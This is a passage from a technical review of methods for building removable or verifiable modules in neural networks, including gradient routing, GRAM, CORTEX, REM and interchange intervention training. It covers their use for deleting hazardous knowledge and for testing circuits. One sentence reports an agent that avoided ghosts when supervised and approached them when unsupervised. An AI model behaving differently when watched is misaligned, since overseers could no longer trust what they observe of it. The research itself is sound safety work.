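The fourth column shows gradient routing as Cloud and colleagues applied it. The right neuron still contributes 0.5 to the answer. Training on the sum doesn't update its *w*, but it does update its *v*, because *v* comes after the masked point. The last column shows a later variant that also prevents the update to *v*. For a French sentence, the designers would mask the left module instead.

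In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty that favoured small values. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but drew nearly the same shape for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is hard to achieve because a code learned from only one set of digits normally works for the other as well.

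### Why a few labels can be enough

Gradient routing is useful mainly when the labels are incomplete, since anyone who could label all the unwanted data could leave it out of training. Cloud and colleagues pretrained a language model with 303 million weights and, wherever the next word was "California", let gradients through only one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. That coordinate also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words. Adding a single number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

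The researchers call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps. Routing a few examples creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help predict related, unlabelled examples. Because the predictions are already better, the rest of the network has less error to learn from.

Researchers tested this on children's stories, treating every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. They added new neurons to a 28-million-weight model, trained it from scratch while routing selected words in the labelled forest stories to those neurons, and then deleted the neurons. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. The advantage remained after further training on 64 forest stories. But the method also made the model worse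 at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

DEMix, a rival method, sends labelled forest stories through one expert and everything else through another. Deleting the forest expert removed the ability only when every forest story was labelled, because the other expert had to learn from any unlabelled ones. Absorption therefore seems to require the designated part to be active on unlabelled text.

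A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, shows that deletion can do a lot of general damage. The researchers routed 20 words common in virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect became selective only after a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology texts, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on web text. The increase on biology was almost as large when the 20 routed words were excluded, so the model had lost more than those words.

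Cloud and colleagues also separated two behaviours in an agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost on a small grid. They supervised only some episodes, meaning they could see which one the agent reached. They routed those episodes to a diamond expert or a ghost expert, and trained on the rest as usual. Using the diamond expert alone, the agent did about as well with 5% of episodes supervised as agents trained by other methods did with 30%. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when supervised and to walk to nearby ones when unsupervised.

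### Masking the weights instead

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) moved the mask from the neurons' outputs to the weights themselves. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. What happens to a text depends on its label:

| Text | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
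| labelled as unwanted | all | reserved parts only |
| labelled as wanted | all except the reserved parts | everything else |
| unlabelled | all | all |

The middle row trains the rest of the model to work alone, so deleting the reserved parts does less damage.

The researchers first trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. They measured how much Spanish reached the rest of the network by counting the Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the model's Spanish after deletion. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model after deletion was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. With filtering, leakage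 is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every Spanish text that the filter misses.

To find out why so little leaked, Shilov and colleagues passed new texts through a trained model without masks and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish texts mostly produced larger relative gradients in the reserved parts, and English texts in the rest. Learning from unlabelled examples therefore shifts toward the reserved weights, as expected from absorption, but only partly, because the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

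Two languages are also unusually easy to tell apart. A harder test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and Wikipedia's article classifier supplied the labels. The model had 254 million weights, and the researchers reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. At the same loss on general subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

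In a relearning test, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to recover an unfiltered model's biology knowledge. The weakly filtered model, whose training data excluded only articles labelled as biology, took 325. A model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, took 50. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general ability. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that had been trained less and had the same general ability, the recovery curves of the masked and weakly filtered models converged in the later stages.

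### GRAM

Both methods so far reserve space for a single unwanted subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use several modules, so that a developer can give different users different abilities from the same model. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small feed-forward networks beside the main one in each layer:

output = core(*x*) + Σ *mᵢ* × moduleᵢ(*x*),

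where *mᵢ* is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label determines which modules are on, and afterwards the developer chooses.

A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module. It always trains the module, but it trains the shared weights, including attention, only some of the time (with probability one half in the main experiment). A batch of general text always trains the core, and a fifth of the time it also runs through a randomly chosen module, so the core learns to work with or without modules.

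The isolation is therefore deliberately incomplete. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights learned from specialist topics. When the shared weights always learned from them, the model got better at topics whose modules were on, but also at topics whose modules were off, and when they never did, it got worse at both.

#### Measuring ability in units of training

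Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so a gap of 0.1 can represent a little training or a lot. The researchers therefore convert losses into training time. They fit a curve to an ordinary model's loss on each subject,

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*a*),

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and *a* are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps that correspond to any loss, and

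compute ratio = steps for the tested model's loss / steps for the ordinary model's final loss.

A tested model's compute ratio for virology is 0.6 if it is as good at virology as the ordinary model was after 12,000 of its 20,000 training steps. A model trained without any virology papers still scores well above zero, because it learns grammar and some biology from general text.

The story experiment has the most complete figures. Its models had 26 million weights, and the specialist subjects were four of the 48 story topics. The relearning test used 128 stories per topic.

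| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, a separate model for each set of topics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA modules on a base without the topics | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. Unlearning looks acceptable before the relearning test, but that test restores almost all of the removed knowledge. The LoRA models score lowest on the removed topics, but they also do worst on general stories, so some of that difference comes from a general loss of ability.

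#### Four specialist domains

The main test trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens from each of four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core network. The general text included papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so a module couldn't appear useful just by learning that format.

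On general text, kept domains and removed domains, GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering. To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed domain (about half a million tokens) and recorded the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but unlearning lost most of its effect.

The researchers then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the data in proportion and keeping only the virology module on. Larger models trained on filtered data remained good at general text and virology but fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed domains. GRAM followed the same trend at every size. The most likely reason is that small models mostly learn general language, which helps in every domain, while larger ones learn more about specific domains.

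The apparent improvement in resistance to relearning is harder to interpret. The relearning sample stayed at 512 passages while the training data grew a hundredfold. By the proportions in the paper, the sample therefore fell from about a fifth of what the smallest model would have seen of a domain to 0.2% for the largest. The results for the two largest sizes also come from one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did better at virology than intended because the researchers had corrected how their software added up gradients but still showed each module extra text to compensate for the old method.

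### Adding a module or separating an old ability

Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with LoRA, a fine-tuning method. They trained a base model only on general text, froze it, and then trained a LoRA module for each specialist domain. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM at 800 million weights, and it tracked the results of filtering as closely as GRAM did up to 5 billion. In a single comparison at 200 million weights, the LoRA version was slightly worse than GRAM at the removed domains, which was the goal, with a compute ratio of 0.61 against GRAM's 0.69. GRAM's modules worked better together. With all four on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas the LoRA modules interfered with one another.

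Removing half of the labels changed the results in models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the base model still learned from specialist papers. Both had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on removed domains, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, which kept all modules on for unlabelled text so that all parts of the model could learn from it. GRAM scored 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for the alternatives.

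This depends on where the shared weights learn and from which texts, not on the shape of the modules. In models with 100 million weights and complete labels, the researchers swapped the designs, building GRAM's modules as LoRA matrices and the added modules as small feed-forward networks, and neither change made much difference. Deleting a LoRA module restores the frozen base model exactly, so any virology the base had learned remains. A LoRA module can therefore easily add a removable ability that the base model lacks, but it doesn't separate out an ability the base already has.

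An ordinary pretrained transformer is a more extreme case than the half-labelled one, because it learned from all of its specialist text without routing. A virology module added to such a model would have the same limitation as FlexOlmo's experts. GRAM avoids this limitation by training the module while the model is still learning the ability, so that the module can absorb it, which is no longer possible after pretraining.

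Testing on half-labelled data may exaggerate GRAM's practical advantage, since a developer with that many labelled papers could train a classifier to find most of the rest. The Wikipedia test is more realistic because it used a real classifier that made natural errors, and masking still beat filtering. It is also unknown whether GRAM's modules stay separate when instruction tuning and reinforcement learning turn the model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues list the effect of these methods among their open questions.

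### Assigning the weights of an existing model

*CORTEX* starts from two pretrained dense models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with 8 and 32 billion weights. It continues training all of their weights on 240,000 labelled samples, 40,000 from each of six domains: general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. Training went through the samples once, in 5,000 updates of 48 samples. No sample was longer than 768 tokens, so the total was at most about 184 million tokens, a small fraction of what the late version of EMO required.

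The method divides the weight matrices into groups. In an attention matrix, a group belongs to one head, and in a feed-forward matrix to 128 neurons. Every group has seven assignment weights that add up to 1, one for a shared module and one for each domain. They start out equal. At each update, the method compares the gradients that the six domains produce in the group and computes

shared score = average similarity between the gradients of every pair of domains

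domain score = the domain's share of the total gradient size − its average similarity to the other domains.

Similarity is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The assignment weights gradually shift towards the module with the highest score. A group becomes shared if the gradients from every domain would change it in the same way, and it goes to the mathematics module if mathematics produces a large gradient in a direction of its own.

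The assignment then acts as a soft gradient mask, scaling each domain's gradient by the sum of the group's shared weight and its weight for that domain. If a group's weights are 0.05 for the shared module, 0.85 for mathematics and 0.02 for each other domain, the group receives 90% of the gradient from a mathematics sample and 7% of the gradient from a legal one.

#### What the lesions show

To remove a module, the researchers shrink each group by its assignment weight for that module, so the group in this example would keep 15% of its strength. They define

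selective lesion score = rise in loss on the module's own domain − average rise on the other five.

A comparison model went through the same procedure, but with random assignments that never changed.

| Model | Assignment | Rise on own domain | Rise on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | learned | 0.156 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | learned | 0.166 | 0.006 |
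| Qwen3-32B | random | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The learned modules are more selective. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers also shuffled the learned assignments among similar groups and removed weights of the same total size. The average score fell from 0.145 to 0.043, so the result depends on which weights the module contains, not just on how much they removed.

These controls don't show whether the training created the modules or found specialised neurons that pretraining had already produced. A method that follows each domain's gradients may well find such neurons, and random and shuffled groups would do worse in either case. A better control would use the learned boundaries to remove the same groups from the ordinary fine-tuned model, which the researchers trained on the same data for as long. The reported lesions cover only the models with learned and random assignments.

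The effect is also fairly small. A rise of 0.156 in loss increases perplexity by about 17%. The 8-billion model's loss averaged 1.730 over the six domains, and would average about 1.886 with each domain's module removed. The ordinary fine-tuned model scored 1.868 with nothing removed. Deleting a module therefore cancels roughly the gain *CORTEX* had made over ordinary fine-tuning, and most of what the model knew about the domain survives. For the larger model, the corresponding losses are 1.644 with the module removed and 1.608 for ordinary fine-tuning.

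The method did well as a way of fine-tuning. It was tested against four alternatives that use routers, including a standard mixture of experts and a set of LoRA experts, with the same data and number of updates. It had the lowest loss in five of six domains at each model size, and beat the best alternative in nine of twelve comparisons on exams and practical tests. Better predictions are a good reason to use the method, but they don't mean its modules can be removed.

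### Moving something out of the old weights

If an ability is already spread through a model, training is unlikely to move it to new neurons. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* to address this problem. They argue that existing knowledge will not move to added neurons because reusing the old ones is easier, so the old neurons must lose the knowledge first. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning show the same tendency to reuse old features.

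They worked with image classifiers in which 1,000 training pictures were corrupt. In one version, these pictures had random wrong labels. In another, the labels of two classes were swapped, and in a third, a small visual mark made the classifier choose a particular class. The developer knows about only some of the corrupt pictures, so retraining on the rest would teach the corruption again. The method has four steps:

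1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Unlearn the known corrupt pictures in the old neurons, without using any other data.
3. Train on all the pictures to repair the damage. All known corrupt pictures share one path through the new neurons, every other picture gets a random path, and unlearning continues in the old neurons.
4. Delete the new neurons.

In a test with the visual mark, the developer had identified half of the corrupt pictures. At first, the old network followed the mark 99% of the time. After five rounds, it did so about 10% of the time, chance level for ten classes. The network still followed the mark when the new path was switched on, so the corruption had moved into the new path, which the researchers could delete.

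Across all three kinds of corruption and ten levels of knowledge, a small convolutional classifier classified 81% of the corrupt pictures correctly after the full method. Retraining from scratch without the known corrupt pictures gave 54%, and the unlearning step alone gave 65%. The full method's accuracy on clean pictures was 91%. A version without redirection, which kept the repeated unlearning and repaired the network on the remaining pictures, still reached 77% on the corrupt pictures, although Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential. Redirection therefore added about four of the 16 points gained over the unlearning step alone, and the repair and repeated unlearning added the rest.

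A thousand bad pictures are a much smaller target than a language model's knowledge of medicine, which shares vocabulary and reasoning with many other subjects. Step 2 would be the main difficulty because it depends on unlearning in the old weights. In the language models described above, unlearning after training mostly suppressed an ability, and a short relearning test brought it back. If the old weights still hold most of the ability, the repair in step 3 could revive it there before the new neurons have learned it.

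## Can a network be made to follow a causal diagram its designers wrote?

Gradient routing lets designers choose where a network learns something, but not how its parts should work together. A causal diagram specifies which variables a network should compute and how each depends on the others. For the sum of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the diagram might define *S* = *a* + *b* and output = *S* + *c*.

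A diagram is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the diagram always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which also uses the example of adding three numbers, contrasts this with probing. A probe can find the partial sum *a* + *b* in a network's activations even if the network never uses it.

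### Training on swapped activations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method, interchange intervention training. It has four steps:

1. Write a diagram that gives the right output for every input.
2. Choose the part of the network that should hold each variable.
3. Use activation patching to replace that part's activations on one input, the base, with its activations on another, the source.
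4. Make the same swap in the diagram, and adjust the network's weights so that its output moves towards the diagram's.

For a variable *V* and the part *P* that should hold it, the loss is

Σ ℓ(diagram's output on *b* with *V* from *s*, network's output on *b* with *P* from *s*),

summed over pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*, where ℓ measures the difference between two outputs. Designers can add this to the ordinary training loss.

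Suppose a network has two neurons, *h*₁ = *a* + 0.5*b* and *h*₂ = 0.5*b* + *c*, and outputs their sum. It always adds correctly, but the designers want *h*₁ to hold *S*, and half of *b* is in the wrong place. Swapping *h*₁ exposes this:

| Base (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Source (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Diagram | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 5 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| 4, 6, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

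To keep the example simple, we train only the two weights on *b*, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. One step on both swaps raises the weight in *h*₁ from 0.5 to 0.58 and lowers the one in *h*₂ from 0.5 to 0.42. The network still adds correctly because the two weights sum to 1. Further steps move the weights towards 1 and 0, respectively, so that *h*₁ holds *a* + *b* and *h*₂ holds *c*. Ordinary training would never have made this change because the network's answers were already right.

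In a deeper network, the correction passes back through both runs, so the layers before *P* learn to store the variable at *P* and the layers after it learn to use it. Geiger and colleagues measure success by interchange accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the diagram give the same output. Their small example network, which computes the logical AND of two inputs, gave the correct answer to every question but matched its diagram on only 26 of 32 swaps. After one training step, it matched on all 32.

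### The original experiments

The first full experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit is a pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top right digit, if it is 4 to 6, the bottom left, and otherwise the bottom right. The training pictures left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, to see whether the network would learn the general rule. The diagram had one variable for each digit, which the researchers aligned with the four quarters of an early layer in an image classifier. These are the results on the test pictures:

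| Training | Correct answers | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, also predicting each digit from its quarter | 0% | 20.5% |
| Extra pictures with swapped quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training, swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Much of the success came from giving the later layers combinations that were missing from the training pictures. In the full method, the researchers did this by also moving a digit's activations from one quarter to another, but swapping quarters of the pictures themselves worked nearly as well (last row). The chosen boundaries also suited the architecture, because this type of network keeps information near its place in the picture. The ordinary network already had an interchange accuracy of 88.8% on the training pictures. Aligning the variables with layers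 closer to the output did not work.

In the second experiment, a network read a command and a map and produced the steps to reach an object. The researchers divided one internal vector into thirds for the object's size, colour and shape, and another into halves for the distances to the object. When they also trained the network to predict the distances from the two halves, it solved 75% of problems with new combinations involving size, compared with 42% after ordinary training. It solved only 15% of problems with routes in a new direction, and its interchange accuracy on them was 12%. Evidently, a network can follow a diagram on familiar inputs but mostly fail to follow it on new ones.

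The third experiment bears most directly on fine-tuning, because it started from BERT, a pretrained transformer with 12 layers. The task was to decide whether one artificial sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The diagram had a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". Geiger and colleagues aligned this variable with the vector at the first sentence's verb, and tried six layers. From layer 6 on, both accuracies were close to 100%. With earlier layers, BERT did worse at the task, so designers can't put a variable in any layer they like.

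A second BERT, fine-tuned on extra examples made by exchanging verb phrases, answered just as well but had a very low interchange accuracy. It serves as a control for the module in the first BERT, because it gives equally good answers without the intended structure. Most of the modules in earlier sections have no such control. The second BERT may still compute the same relation somewhere else. The first BERT is still a success for designers who need the relation in a chosen place, though only for one variable in an artificial language.

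### Parts outside the diagram

The method swaps only the parts that the designers aligned with a variable. Suppose the addition network has two more neurons, *h*₃ = *a* + *b* and *h*₄ = −(*a* + *b*), and adds their outputs to the total. These outputs cancel in every normal run and every swap of *h*₁, so the loss can be zero. But if we swap only *h*₃ in the first example, the output on the base rises from 6 to 13.

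Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, closed this gap with strict interchange intervention training. It also swaps each part *U* that has no counterpart in the diagram, and adds the loss

Σ ℓ(correct output on *b*, network's output on *b* with *U* from *s*).

Training now penalizes the network whenever such a swap changes its answer. The researchers wanted transformers with known circuits so that others could test circuit-finding methods on them. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to follow programs compiled with Tracr and one to follow a simplified circuit for the John and Mary task.

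In the 16 models studied in detail, the strict method worked as intended. Parts outside the circuit rarely changed the output, whereas they often did in models trained without the strict loss. Both versions matched their diagrams on all aligned swaps in the validation data. On the benchmark, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a rival method that learns which parts to keep, although earlier comparisons had found the two about equal.

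These networks are tiny, and each does only one job. The John and Mary model has six layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and each step of its diagram gets an entire layer. Even at this size, training can fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried the strict method on 30 more programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The original researchers had set the weight of the strict loss separately for each task, from 0.4 to 10, so some of these failures may be due to poor tuning.

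### Use on pretrained language models

Since 2024, published attempts to use interchange training on pretrained language models seem to have been few and partial. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to make a language-model explainer imitate the classifier whose decisions it describes, so the explainer is matched to another network's structure rather than to a diagram written by a person.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to imposing a diagram, though one with only a single arrow. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons, and the intended arrow runs from the neuron to the report. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the true values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote a neuron in a late layer, the reports were no better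 than chance unless the neuron was at the end of the text. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals, which the researchers call causal bypass.

They then trained the model to report the neuron's value after overwriting it with a random one, drawn from a range ten times as wide as the neuron's natural range. This is simpler than interchange training, which takes its replacement values from a second input. After this training, the model's reports followed the overwritten values much better, especially for neurons in the middle layers, and did not get worse on normal text. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali.

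This is good evidence that fine-tuning can create a chosen connection in a pretrained language model, at least for models with one or two billion weights. The skill did not transfer to neurons or layers that were not used in training, so designers would need training data for each connection they want. Results were generally worse when the LoRA weights were active only on the question, not on the text before it, so the model apparently had to change how it processed that text as well as how it answered.

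### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the diagram is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. But nobody can test every pair for a realistic task. Three numbers from 1 to 10 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, and a language model accepts a practically unlimited number of texts. Developers therefore train and test on samples, and the second experiment shows that agreement can fail badly outside them. Geiger and colleagues also swapped one variable at a time, so their training did not directly test what happens when two change together.

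A backup can survive even if the losses are zero on every pair. Suppose another neuron, *B*, also holds *a* + *b*, and the output layer reads *B* only when *h*₁ is zero. With numbers from 1 to 10, *a* + *b* is at least 2, so no swap ever sets *h*₁ to zero. Swapping *h*₁ changes the answer exactly as the diagram predicts, and swapping *B* changes nothing, so the strict loss is zero too. But if someone sets *h*₁ to zero, the output layer reads *B* and the network still adds correctly, so the intended module would fail the remove-only test.

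This is a concern for pretrained models, which have such backups from the start. Something similar may happen in the InterpBench models. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average, only components inside the intended circuits mattered. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuits mattered too. The researchers say the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many people consider ablation with zeros unreliable because the network may never encounter that value.

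Swaps can also create unnatural activations. A network that receives half its activations from a text about law and half from a text about cooking may be in a state that no single text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such shifts with three common methods of intervention. The paper calls them harmless if they don't affect the output, and pernicious if they activate otherwise dormant pathways. In the second case, a fine-tuned network could pass the swap test through a new pathway but still use its old circuit in normal operation. To reduce the risk, the paper adapts a loss that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

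### Can a flexible alignment make any network fit?

In the examples so far, the designers chose the alignment before training. Researchers who study a finished network usually have to search for an alignment, and a variable may be spread over many neurons. A common method, distributed alignment search, therefore transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and transforms the result back. This transformation, called the alignment map, is normally a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

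Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the map, practically any network fits any diagram that gives the same outputs. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough for the diagram, that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer can lead to every output. If each input produces unique activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute the diagram's output after the swap, and set activations that produce that output. The map then does the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

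The experiments went beyond the theorem and included networks that could not do the task. The researchers used the John and Mary task and a diagram with one variable, which records whether the first or second name is the giver's. Pythia language models with random weights reached essentially 100% interchange accuracy when the map was flexible. In the 410-million-weight version, a flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations fitted nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

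#### The replies

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and agrees that such a network implements the diagram in a minimal sense, because someone can use the map to control the output. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training. A map that has only memorised the training examples won't help with that. Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this reply. A flexible map they tested failed on names that were not in its training data. For another small task, they could not find a good map for one of the diagrams, even though one should exist according to the theorem.

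A second reply is to allow only simple maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that these can mislead too. They started from a rule that no competent English model follows, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. Pythia-1B has one direction in its activations that separates men from women and another that pushes the next verb towards the plural. A rotation, followed by a linear change to two coordinates, linked these directions, so that swapping the subject's sex also changed the verb's number.

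The same thing happened with a more plausible diagram. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a natural diagram has a variable for carrying the one. If that variable's value is swapped in from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer to 27 + 64 should change from 91 to 81. The researchers found a map that made such swaps work, but when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model apparently hardly relies on these dimensions, although the small loss could also be explained by another part of the model taking over when they are removed.

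The objection is less serious for interchange training than for the analysis of finished models. A flexible search changes only the description of a network, whereas training with a fixed alignment changes the network itself. Designers who name the neurons in advance also can't search afterwards for a map that makes the network appear to follow their diagram. The objection would apply again if they learned a flexible map along with the weights, or used one to show that a control model lacks the structure. The objection also makes high interchange accuracy weak evidence on its own. Designers should at least test swaps with kinds of input that were missing from training, and check whether the network fails at the task without the module.

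### Someone has to write the diagram

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in interchange training, the researcher has to supply the causal structure. Designers need to know the value of each variable for every training input, and what the output should be for every combination of values, including combinations that no real input produces. They don't need to describe every step. The diagram for the digit pictures used a lookup of which digit each picture showed, and the network had to learn how to recognise it.

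This may be possible for some safety decisions. A diagram could have a variable for whether a request is harmful and an output for whether the model refuses. If that variable's value is copied from a request for a nerve agent into a request for a bread recipe, the model should refuse to give the recipe. People would have to label the requests, and their disagreements about what is harmful would become part of the training data. The diagram would also specify only whether the model refuses, not what a helpful answer contains.

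For many other abilities, nobody could provide the correct output. If a variable held an essay's plan, the diagram would have to specify the text that results when the plan of an essay on tax law is swapped into an essay on birdsong. A model's knowledge of virology is harder still to diagram, because it consists of many facts with no agreed list of variables. Designers can still try to isolate such knowledge with gradient routing, which only requires people to recognise which texts are about virology.

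## How can one check that a module is real?

Someone who says that "this part does this job, and nothing else does" claims both that the part can do the job and that the rest of the network can't. Designers who credit their training method with the module also claim that the module would not exist without that method. The six checks below run from weakest to strongest, and each rules out a false conclusion that the earlier ones allow.

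### A structural score

A score such as clusterability can be computed from the weights alone. Comparing it with the score for shuffled weights keeps us from concluding that a group of neurons is separate merely because somebody drew a boundary around it. But a network can score well without having learned anything. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes networks trained on random data that they never learned to classify. Even 1,000 passes through the data did not make them more clusterable, but pruning did, just by making the weights sparse.

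Differences between circuits are also only structural evidence. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five small language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In four of the five models, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. The researchers call such differences in structure without matching differences in function "phantom specialization". Their method can also detect real specialization. In six small transformers that used separate components for two different rules, it found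 differences in both structure and function.

### Removing and keeping the module

The keep-only and remove-only tests measure a module's function, but switching off any few hundred neurons does some harm. Comparing the module with random sets of neurons of the same size helps show whether the module is special or the network is merely fragile. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) made this comparison for clusters of neurons and found that even clusters based only on weights mattered more than random ones.

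Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. They drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the candidate reproduces the model's behaviour better than 90% of such circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100. They also devised three stricter tests, which require that the circuit perform as well as the whole model, that the rest of the model retain nothing relevant to the task, and that the circuit contain no unnecessary connections.

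Two circuits that researchers had written into a network's weights passed all three strict tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, one passed two tests and another passed one. The other two, the John and Mary circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year, passed none. Removing any of the four still did more damage than removing random connections from elsewhere in the model. But measuring damage alone can mislead. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a slightly altered prompt, replacing only the John and Mary circuit's activations did more damage than replacing the entire model's.

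### A control model

Comparing a module with random sets of neurons doesn't show whether its neurons were already specialised before fine-tuning. In an invented example, designers pick 500 neurons that respond strongly to numbers and fine-tune a model to make them its arithmetic module. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when the designers remove neurons.

| Neurons removed | Arithmetic | Grammar | Law |
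|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 chosen neurons, specially trained model | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 500 random neurons, specially trained model | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| The same 500 chosen neurons, control model | 38 | 3 | 5 |

The special training added at most 2.5 points to the module's apparent specialisation in arithmetic. The first two rows show that removing the module lowers the arithmetic score by 36.5 points more than the scores on other subjects, while removing random neurons produces no such pattern. But in the control model, the difference is already 34 points. The extra 2.5 points could easily be chance, and the designers would have to train several models of each kind to find out whether they are. This sort of comparison with a control model led Golechha and colleagues to withdraw their claim that clustering makes modules specialise.

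Comparing the same neurons in both models is fair if the designers fixed the boundary before training. If their method chooses the boundary during training, they should run the same search on the control model, because its arithmetic neurons may be somewhere else.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A module can pass all these tests on one set of prompts and fail on others. Testing it on different inputs can show, for example, that a module that seems to do arithmetic only handles sums in a particular format. In an early study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that even familiar templates can reveal failures if one looks at the worst cases as well as the average. They paired each of 1,000 task prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they calculated the KL divergence,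 which measures how far the circuit's predictions differ from the model's.

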